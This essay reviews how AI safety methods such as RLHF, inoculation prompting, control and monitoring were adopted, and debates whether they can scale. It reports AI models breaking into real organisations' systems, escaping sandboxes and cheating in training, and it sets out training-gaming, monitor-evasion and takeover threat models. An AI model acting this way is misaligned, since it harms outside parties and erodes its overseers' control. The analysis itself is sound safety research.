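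A delay can hurt the company a lot without giving everyone else much more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and better algorithms found in November can still go into an AI model that starts training in January. Lifland thinks the group's estimate is slightly too low.

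As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects that doing this for every new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from Lifland's group to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

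| What a developer does | What it postpones | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starts one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waits 60 days before using each new model for AI research | Superintelligence | 126 days |

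A waiting period works better in this model because it recurs with each generation, when AI would otherwise speed up its own development. The effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous generation of AI, which is only slightly worse.

These forecasts cover only timing, which wasn't Anthropic's main reason for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same day. The delay should count as influence if those improvements go into the model, which won't be clear until Anthropic has trained it.

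### Promises and grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company practices more broadly. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Developer | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
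| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Most of the adoption described here happened at the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and DeepSeek and Mistral had not published safety frameworks. So a method that becomes standard at the top three may still have no effect on several other companies that build very capable models. RLHF is an exception that spread almost everywhere, as we would expect of a method that makes chatbots better.

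The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Within four months, however, OpenAI had paused twice, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed a major training run. Promises were a poor guide to behaviour here, because both companies did more than they had recently been willing to commit to. This is somewhat reassuring, but these decisions were discretionary, so either company could choose differently next time.

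The grades are a limited measure of influence. Besides technical methods, they cover matters such as whistleblowing, privacy and military contracts. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute itself organised. A company could also improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. But the low scores for existential safety fit the histories above. The reviewers doubted that interpretability and reading a model's reasoning were sufficient, because "detection is not prevention", and these are two of the areas where developers have been most active.

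### What counting papers can show

In an earlier attempt to see where the companies were putting their effort, Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Area | Papers | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Standard in production |
| Interpreting networks' internal mechanisms | 19 | Some use in tests; simpler probes in production |
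| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Adversarial training is standard, though attacks still succeed |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Can trigger stronger safeguards |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 | Led to inoculation prompting |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Central to OpenAI's response in 2026 |

The number of papers on a method was a poor predictor of whether developers later used it. Companies published 19 papers on internal mechanisms and none on control, but by 2026 OpenAI depended heavily on control measures, including sandboxes, monitors and the ability to stop a run. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, did much of the early work on control, which suggests that outsiders can influence developers. But companies have long restricted and monitored their employees' access to computers, and might have extended this to AI agents even without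 research on control.

Delaney and colleagues also looked at incentives, because companies don't publish everything. They expected companies' incentives to study three areas to grow little. They rightly left control off that list, but they included deliberately misaligned models. That forecast looks wrong, since Anthropic's study of cheating used such a model and changed how Anthropic trains Claude.

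A larger analysis from 2026 instead examined whether researchers could have obtained the main results of 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 without a frontier model. An AI model scored 477 of them on a scale from 1 (no AI model needed) to 4 (impossible without a frontier model). It gave 13 of them, or 2.7%, the top score. Another 33% had benefited from more capable models without strictly needing them, and the remaining 64% had used weaker models or none.

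The most cited quarter of the work depended more on capable models, with 7.3% needing a frontier model and 48% benefiting from stronger ones. Leading AI companies contributed to 52% of the most cited work, compared with 36% of all the work whose authors had known affiliations. Someone might conclude that research has to happen near the frontier to be influential.

Citation counts don't show whether a safety method has changed how leading models are built. Researchers may cite a paper to disagree with it. The original debate paper is one of the best known in AI safety, but no developer is known to train production models with debate. Inoculation prompting was used in Claude's training about two months after two papers introduced it, before many people had a chance to cite them. Papers from well-known companies may also attract more citations than work of the same quality from elsewhere.

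The scores are rough. When the analysis's author checked ten by hand, five matched exactly and the rest were off by one point. But none of the disagreements involved the top score, and only 5% of a sample of 100 received it even under instructions designed to favour high scores. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that researchers outside the leading companies could have done most of this work. Citation counts reveal little about whether the companies would then have used it.

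### What the adopted methods have in common

| Method | First proposed | First known use by a leading developer | Likely without safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | Production models, 2022 | Probably, but later |
| Written specifications | 2022 | Production models, 2023 | Probably, but perhaps not in public |
| Inoculation prompting | 2025 | Production models, 2025 | Less likely |
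| Leaving reasoning untrained | 2024 | Production models, 2024 | Partly |
| Probes | 2016 | Production monitoring, by 2026 | Probably |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | 2023 | Tests before release, 2025 | Unclear |
| Debate and amplification | 2018 | Only in altered forms | Unclear |

Developers now use the first five methods to train or run production models. Each fitted into a process the developer already had. RLHF added a stage after pretraining, a specification replaced instructions that raters would have needed anyway, and a probe uses numbers the model already produces. Debate would require developers to train a critic alongside the model, and its advantage in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was about two percentage points.

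The adopted methods also solved a problem that developers could already see. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning caught real cheating. Sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful prompts than a simpler, cheaper tool, so a company that only wanted to catch misuse had no reason to prefer them. Debate's main purpose is to judge work that people can't judge on their own, and for most of its history developers had few models that could produce such work.

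Commercial value only partly explains which methods developers adopted. RLHF and written specifications clearly made products better, but inoculation prompting does very little for sales and succeeded because it took almost no money or effort. A method may therefore need either to bring a commercial benefit or to take very little money and effort, at least outside a crisis. The pauses met neither condition, and OpenAI paused only after its own models had escaped their sandboxes.

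Being invented inside a leading company doesn't explain why some safety methods have changed how leading models are built and others haven't. RLHF and constitutional AI began inside such companies, but so did debate and amplification, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of the work on sparse autoencoders.

Seven histories can't support firm rules, however. Suppose that some feature has no effect on adoption and that half of all methods have it. The chance that all five adopted methods would have it and the other two wouldn't is 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. That sounds convincing. But someone who looks through 20 such features, each independent of the others, has a

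1 − (127/128)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

or 15% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly by luck. The real chance is probably higher, because people can adjust their description of a feature until it fits.

A method can look easy to add once it has become standard, so ease may not explain why developers adopted it. RLHF looks easy to add now that every large developer has the software and the raters. In 2017, it required a kind of training that few language researchers used, and Leike's team later needed about nine months to apply it to GPT-3. If debate became standard next year, we could say it had been easy to add all along because it only adds a critic to ordinary reinforcement learning.

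Companies may also use methods they have never described, and other methods may have failed so early that nobody remembers them. Either group could contain exceptions to the pattern. Researchers could get better evidence by recording which methods they expect developers to adopt and checking a few years later, as we can now do with Delaney and colleagues' forecasts.

Developers chose all five adopted methods using results from the models they had at the time. They would therefore have rejected a method that worked only on much more capable systems, and they could have adopted one that will stop working on such systems.

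## Could today's methods reach superhuman AI, and would they be applied well enough?

Christiano gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A critic replied in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that these methods don't work even on today's models. The two disagree partly about what the methods could achieve and partly about how well anyone has used them.

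### What counts as breaking down

In the same essay, Christiano writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. The critic asked how methods that fail to align current systems could have a 70–80% chance of working on superhuman ones.

Christiano answered that methods break down, by his definition, when people can't use them "to get competitive work out of an AI system without having it take over". A model that cheats on its tests is misaligned, but if developers can still get useful work from it and it hasn't seized control, the methods haven't broken down in this sense. The critic said this cleared up most of the confusion.

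The word "competitive" makes the definition stricter. A developer could probably prevent a takeover by restricting a model so tightly that it was almost useless, but methods that can do no better than this count as having broken down. Christiano's test of whether a method is applicable therefore also covers part of what makes it influential. He doesn't specify how large a safety tax a competitive system can have. Someone who would accept a 30% tax should expect breakdown to be less likely than someone who would accept only 3%.

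### How the methods could fail together

Christiano sorts the large majority of alignment research into three families. In one, researchers try to understand and shape how models generalise, so that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. The danger is *training-gaming*, in which a model does whatever training will reward, regardless of what its developers intended. Christiano thinks very capable models might do this however developers set up the details of training, in which case every method in the family would fail at once.

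Training-gaming could lead to a takeover because a model that developers penalise for cheating may learn only to avoid the penalty. If it becomes capable enough, it could cheat without being penalised by escaping human control. If the developers then catch it, regain control and retrain it, they give it a reason to stop people from catching it or regaining control next time. A model with long-term goals of its own, which is the case that worries Hubinger, might be even harder to notice.

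Another family of methods consists of monitoring and control, which try to stop a takeover attempt from succeeding, and changes to training that remove the incentive for one. Christiano writes that even people optimistic about these methods typically expect them to fail once people relying on untrusted AI advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors flag 100 actions, two of which are malicious, and an expert reviews them all. If the expert recognises 90% of the malicious actions and wrongly condemns 5% of the harmless ones, about 27% of the condemned actions are malicious, and the company can investigate those closely. If the work becomes so hard to follow that the expert recognises only 60% of the malicious actions and wrongly condemns 40% of the harmless ones, about 3% of the condemned actions are malicious, hardly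 more than the 2% before the review. The company then couldn't tell whether its AI monitors had found a real threat or raised false alarms.

The third family of methods aims to detect misalignment, for example with better tests or interpretability. A warning is useful only if developers can respond to it. They can put more effort into the other two kinds of method, but more effort may no longer help. They can also delay, but this becomes harder the longer the delay has to last.

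Existing methods break down only if they fail both to shape generalisation and to prevent malicious behaviour. If these failures were independent and equally likely, a 25% chance of both would require a 50% chance of each. But a model that is good at gaming its training is probably also good at hiding from monitors. If efforts to prevent malicious behaviour failed in 80% of the cases where training-gaming was unavoidable, a 31% chance of unavoidable training-gaming would be enough to give the same 25% (0.31 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25).

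### Why 20–30% is not the chance of a takeover

Christiano's overall probability of an AI takeover is similar to his probability of breakdown, which he calls a bit of a coincidence. People might find a new approach after existing methods break down, or agree not to build AI they can't control. And a takeover could happen although the methods were good enough, because developers used them badly. If *B* is breakdown and *T* is takeover,

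P(*T*) = P(*B*) × P(*T* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*T* given not *B*)

Suppose P(*B*) and P(*T*) are both 25%. Many combinations of the other two probabilities fit.

| Chance of takeover if methods break down | Chance of takeover if they don't | Share of the takeover risk that comes from poor implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | None |
| 80% | 7% | 20% |
| 60% | 13% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 60% |

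Christiano's comments rule out the top row. He thinks that if methods break down, there is a good chance of finding another approach in time, and that if they don't, there is a very good chance they won't be implemented well enough.

Another reader thought that a very good chance of poor implementation conflicted with only a 20–30% chance of takeover. Christiano replied that people could still avoid a takeover in those cases, for instance by coordinating. That answers most of the objection, but he had also called it "fairly likely" that existing methods could scale in principle and that an AI takeover would happen anyway. That combination can't be more likely than a takeover itself, so "fairly likely" has to mean 30% at most, and less if any of the risk comes from existing methods breaking down.

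The split affects what researchers should work on. In the bottom row, perfect use of existing methods would remove 15 of the 25 percentage points of risk, while a new method that always worked after existing methods broke down would remove 10. Christiano acknowledges that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

### Whether anyone has really tried existing methods

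The critic accepted Christiano's definition but saw no technique in production with "a shot at scaling further". In the critic's view, companies' alignment work is mostly more reinforcement learning, in training environments only vaguely associated with good behaviour, and models behave about as they would if developers had trained them only to be economically useful. The critic also thought supervision was so poor that developers took weeks to notice their models hacking into other companies.

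Christiano agrees that today's models are misaligned, but doesn't think they show the most that existing methods can do. He thinks developers could significantly reduce the probability of a takeover by putting much more effort into applying those methods.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "technique". Christiano includes adjusting the training environments, training a model on documents that describe the intended behaviour, and having a second model monitor how customers use the first. Ideally, researchers would change parts of training that don't affect competitiveness and learn how each change affects generalisation. The critic was willing to count unsystematic adjustments too, but pointed out that almost all alignment research would then qualify, because such adjustments and pretraining make up most of what AI researchers already do.

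The critic insisted that the point was what most of the field works on, which is a question of fact. Arb Research's staffing estimate and Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers offer some support, since both show a lot of effort going into post-training and human feedback. But we can't infer how far a method can scale from the number of people working on it.

They also disagree about whether alignment training has made any noticeable difference. The audit by Chen and colleagues is evidence that it has, because the released Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than an early version that had missed most of its alignment training. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models behave as if nobody had tried to align them, unless the models behave differently outside the audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether a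 company's training has just taught its models to game alignment benchmarks.

Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, has a much higher opinion of current models than the critic does. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after ideal reflection. He thought the choice between them would be close, and that he would probably choose Claude. This is one person's impression, written before the hacking incidents of 2026.

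The critic's evidence was that those incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, the extra investment achieved little. But there were very few serious incidents, so one company's models could be several times as dangerous as another's even if their counts were similar. If a company finds four incidents, and we treat them as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the number we should expect from models like its own runs from about one to ten.

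By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed only in degree. The critic accepted that existing methods might scale if developers went much more slowly, and called the case for relying on small adjustments to training very weak but not impossible. Christiano said only that he was more optimistic about such adjustments.

### Bad security or bad alignment

Anthropic has examined several of the incidents in detail, and they show how hard it is to separate a method's limits from flaws in its implementation. In four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside company, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and connected to the real internet.

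Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and a separate one at the UK's AI Security Institute, to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Either correct configuration or a model that stopped when its targets seemed real would have prevented all four break-ins. People can therefore cite the same events as evidence of either an implementation failure or an alignment failure.

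The AI Security Institute's incident is harder to blame on configuration, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic described incidents of this kind in a letter to Congress as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz sees a similar divide in opinions of the company. Anthropic has some problems to fix but could plausibly succeed if the main requirement is to care about safety and run operations very well. If the problems go well beyond that, no company is in a good position.

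Anthropic's search for the incidents supports both Christiano and the critic. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic didn't discover until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no others as severe.

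The company could have searched much more widely with tools it already had, which is what Christiano means by not pushing existing methods to their limits. The incident also supports the critic's complaint about supervision, because a model broke into a real system and nobody at the company knew for about seven months.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment throughout their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being either aligned or too weak to cause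 such harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

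The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The reason for the low risk matters because limited capability doesn't last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals and, if it does, a 2% chance that it can cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk is

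0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and is no better aligned, the risk is 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

It is also getting harder to show that a model is too weak. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated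 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The absence of known disasters is weak evidence too. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR's confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. But an early version of the model had carried out the January break-in, which nobody had yet found. The break-in happened in a test with some safeguards switched off, so it doesn't contradict the record of public use, but it shows that a clean record is weaker evidence when supervision is poor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its own risk rating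 from "very low" to "low" in August because of the hacking incidents.

METR's findings fit Christiano's belief that existing systems won't take over, and the weak monitoring suggests there is room for improvement. But the most important defence is one that no alignment method provides. The findings fit the critic's view equally well, because the risk would also have been low if alignment methods achieved nothing and the models were too weak. We therefore can't tell from METR's agreement that the risk was low whether Christiano or the critic is right.

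### What would change either view

A more direct test would compare two copies of the same base model, one with alignment training and one trained only to be useful. Researchers could put both in realistic situations unseen in training, where breaking into another system would help with the task. If the aligned copy broke in much less often, the critic would have to accept that alignment training has an effect outside the usual benchmarks. If both broke in equally often, Christiano would have less reason to think that existing methods have much unused potential.

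Developers' recent efforts could also provide evidence. OpenAI has improved its monitoring, and Anthropic has delayed a model to work on alignment and security. If serious incidents become rarer while models become more capable, poor implementation was probably a large part of the problem. But incident counts could mislead, because better monitoring finds a larger share of incidents. If the true number fell from ten to six while the share developers noticed rose from 30% to 90%, the known number would rise from three to about five.

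Continued failures despite much greater effort would support the critic's view, particularly if models kept doing things that training had specifically penalised, as happened in OpenAI's September escape. It would be more worrying if models stopped misbehaving only where developers could see them, because that is how Christiano expects models that try to avoid penalties to behave.

Researchers could also look for the point at which control stops working. They could plant malicious actions in a frontier model's work, point them out to experts along with some harmless ones, and ask which are malicious. The experts could consult AI advisers that are sometimes deceptive. If the experts did little better than guessing, monitoring that relies on human judgment would be close to its limit for work of that kind, however carefully a company ran it.

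## Does wide use of a safety method make AI safer?

Christiano thinks developers could make an AI takeover less likely by putting much more effort into the methods they already have. This assumes that using a safety method more makes AI safer. But a widely used method can leave people no safer, or less safe, and RLHF is the example researchers have argued about most.

### Methods that make products better

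Companies adopted RLHF largely because it made chatbots more useful. Critics argue that this usefulness attracted customers and investment and brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. He saw it as a step towards amplification and debate, which also train models on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in what would happen when people could no longer judge a model's work. It is also hard to persuade people to fix a method's flaws before anyone has built it.

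He argued that the harms were small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' income, and they would have developed it anyway once it became important. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than two months earlier, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano, who wrote the post, gave more credit to the convenient chat interface and to people not having noticed how good language models had become. He also pointed out that OpenAI had recently released one model trained by supervised learning and another trained with RLHF, and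 that the difference between them was modest.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed, because the critic was counting $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1–4 weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was aggressive towards users, and one commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that companies couldn't make a viable product without RLHF. Another reader instead thought Microsoft had done a poor job, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not.

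Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by working on it, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. I think he is right, but timing matters for the harms too, and getting popular chatbots early may have been one of them.

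Suppose that 1,000 people will be working on alignment when AI becomes dangerous. Bringing that date forward by two weeks would lose about 38 researcher-years of work, and bringing it forward by 12 weeks would lose about 230. To make up for this, early work on RLHF would have to be worth more than that to later researchers. Christiano thinks the real loss is smaller, because holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then to catch up faster.

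But he conceded that most follow-ups to RLHF hadn't worked well on models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to the companies and worked on something else in the meantime. The concession is serious because his main reason for developing RLHF was to make those later methods possible.

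Woodside and Hendrycks prefer to avoid the trade-off by choosing research that improves safety without improving general capabilities. For example, image classifiers tend to get better at detecting unusual inputs as they become more accurate, so a researcher can improve this safety measure just by building a more accurate classifier. But if the trend continued to 100% accuracy, the detection score would still be only about 88%, where random guessing would score 50%. A higher score would require a method that improves detection at a given level of accuracy.

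They are wary of training on human preferences because people prefer smarter models. They accept that even pure safety work might speed up AI slightly, since companies are more willing to deploy systems that seem safe. Avoiding any such effect would rule out even discussing the dangers of AI, because that also draws attention to AI.

This rule would probably have excluded RLHF and other methods that companies adopt because they improve products. It would still allow inoculation prompting, which does little for sales.

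### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers often compare models on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a benchmark mostly measures capability, a developer can raise a model's score by making it more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change adds ten points of capability and raises the score by 8, while another adds ten points of safety and raises it by 2. A developer who relied on the score would choose the first change, even though the second does more for safety.

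To find out how common this is, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They combined each model's results into a general capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation between two rankings ranges from 100% if they are identical to −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

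| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
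| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative figures mean more capable models did worse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including tests of what a model knows about ethics. Most tests of how a model tends to behave did not, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

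Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and results can depend heavily on how it is measured. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also includes the term *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. This term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure without that term.

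A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be important. If smarter models repeat fewer misconceptions, that is an improvement, but safety researchers may not need to work on it. A correlation across models also doesn't show what a method does to any one model, so the Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that developers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, some questions in the bias benchmark BBQ have answers in the text. Its creators included them only for contrast with ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind has used them as a safety measure.

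Later studies have found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, was more closely related to reasoning than to other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

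Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were an exception. Models that scored well on them tended to score badly on tests of whether they accept harmless ones. A developer who used only one kind of test could therefore raise the model's score by making it too cautious or too compliant.

Benchmarks for AI agents seem to have a different problem, which is that more capable models don't consistently score better on safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that knowledge and reasoning scores correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but had no consistent relationship with safety. More capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models. Similarly, *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality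 and their tendency to avoid unsafe actions.

So scores on these agent benchmarks don't simply track capability, but they don't agree on which models are safe either. Three of them ranked the same 18 models differently, which isn't surprising because they test different behaviours. One, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, *F*₁, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

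*F*₁ = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that score is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

A benchmark can also stop being informative as models improve. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that once most models do well on a test, it may not distinguish between them, even if it still works for weaker ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test isolated, single-turn interactions, which reveal little about an agent that works for hours.

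Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. That would help, but developers also have better evidence than benchmark scores. For example, OpenAI's monitors caught models actually cheating during training. That result is harder to achieve just by making a model more capable, although a monitor that catches today's cheating might miss more skilful attempts.

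### Trust that outlasts a method

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that people confuse two problems. Product alignment means getting current AI systems to do approximately what we ask. Superintelligence alignment means building minds that would still be safe if they became far more capable than people. According to the essay, treating progress on the first as progress on the second gives much of the AI safety community "a false sense of security".

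Companies have good reasons to work on product alignment. It suits the machine learning experts they employ, it makes money, and they can test their ideas by experiment. The essay argues that experiments become much less reliable when their subject is a superhuman agent, which might fake the data or produce results designed to persuade the researchers. If a theory is badly wrong, there may be nobody left to correct it.

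A safety method that works can also lead people to use a system for dangerous tasks more often. Suppose a method halves the chance that any one task causes a serious accident, and a reassured company then gives the model four times as many dangerous tasks. The expected number of serious accidents doubles.

Some readers thought the essay set an unreasonable standard. It says a system isn't aligned in the original sense if people can use it to write code that removes another model's safeguards. But a well-meaning model might write such code for researchers who say they are studying how to defend against it. Another reader suggested that models don't need to be what prevents dangerous AI, since governments could monitor AI development as they monitor nuclear weapons.

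One reader asked why current methods should fail on more capable models, since each model might hold the values in its constitution more deeply than the one before. Someone else replied that companies should have to show that their methods will carry over, instead of waiting for critics to show that they won't. Either way, as Hubinger points out, good behaviour from models that people can check is weak evidence of how models they can't check will behave.

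One commenter suggested replacing the essay's terms with "local" and "asymptotic" alignment. A method gives local alignment if it works within a known range. Asymptotic alignment would require some reason to expect our uncertainty about a system's alignment to fall as the system does more work. These terms are probably more useful, because developers who use them have to say how far they expect a method to work.

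In his defence of RLHF, Christiano considered the similar worry that it covers up problems that people would otherwise have to fix properly. He thought this was too optimistic about how people respond to superficial problems, because without RLHF they would have tried many other quick fixes first. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study the problems that RLHF hides.

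That is a good argument against withholding a method. But a company can't use it to decide how far to trust one, and it doesn't help much if the company never runs those experiments.

### When only careful developers use a method

Companies that worry about safety are more likely than others to adopt a costly method, and so more likely to fall behind. They may also turn down profitable contracts. If investors move their money to faster companies, and those companies use their better models to speed up research, a small gap could grow. Safety research could then make a careless developer more likely to build the most capable AI.

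Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how far the careful developer falls behind. Suppose there are two developers, and only the one that leads when AI becomes dangerous can cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful one leads and 30% if the careless one does. A new method halves the risk for whoever uses it.

| Who uses the method | Chance that the careful developer leads | Overall chance of disaster |
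|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 20% |
| Only the careful developer, at a low cost | 45% | 19% |
| Only the careful developer, at a high cost | 30% | 22.5% |
| Both | 50% | 10% |

With these numbers, if only the careful developer uses the method, it helps as long as that developer's chance of leading stays above 40%. A method that adds 10% to running costs, and so causes a delay of about two weeks, is unlikely to lower the chance that far, but one that causes a year's delay might. The best result comes from getting both developers to use the method, either through regulation or by making it less expensive.

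The evidence so far doesn't suggest that caution has badly hurt AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and all three are among the leading developers. But this may be because successful companies can afford larger safety teams, and none of the three had made many serious sacrifices for safety before 2026. It would be more worrying if companies that paused or delayed training began to fall behind those that didn't.

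### Ngo's definition of alignment research

If a method's effects on products can be harmful as well as helpful, they may be a poor guide to what researchers should work on. Richard Ngo has proposed defining alignment research by its own properties rather than by its effects. He argues that it is hard to predict what a discovery will lead to. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they expect different dangers.

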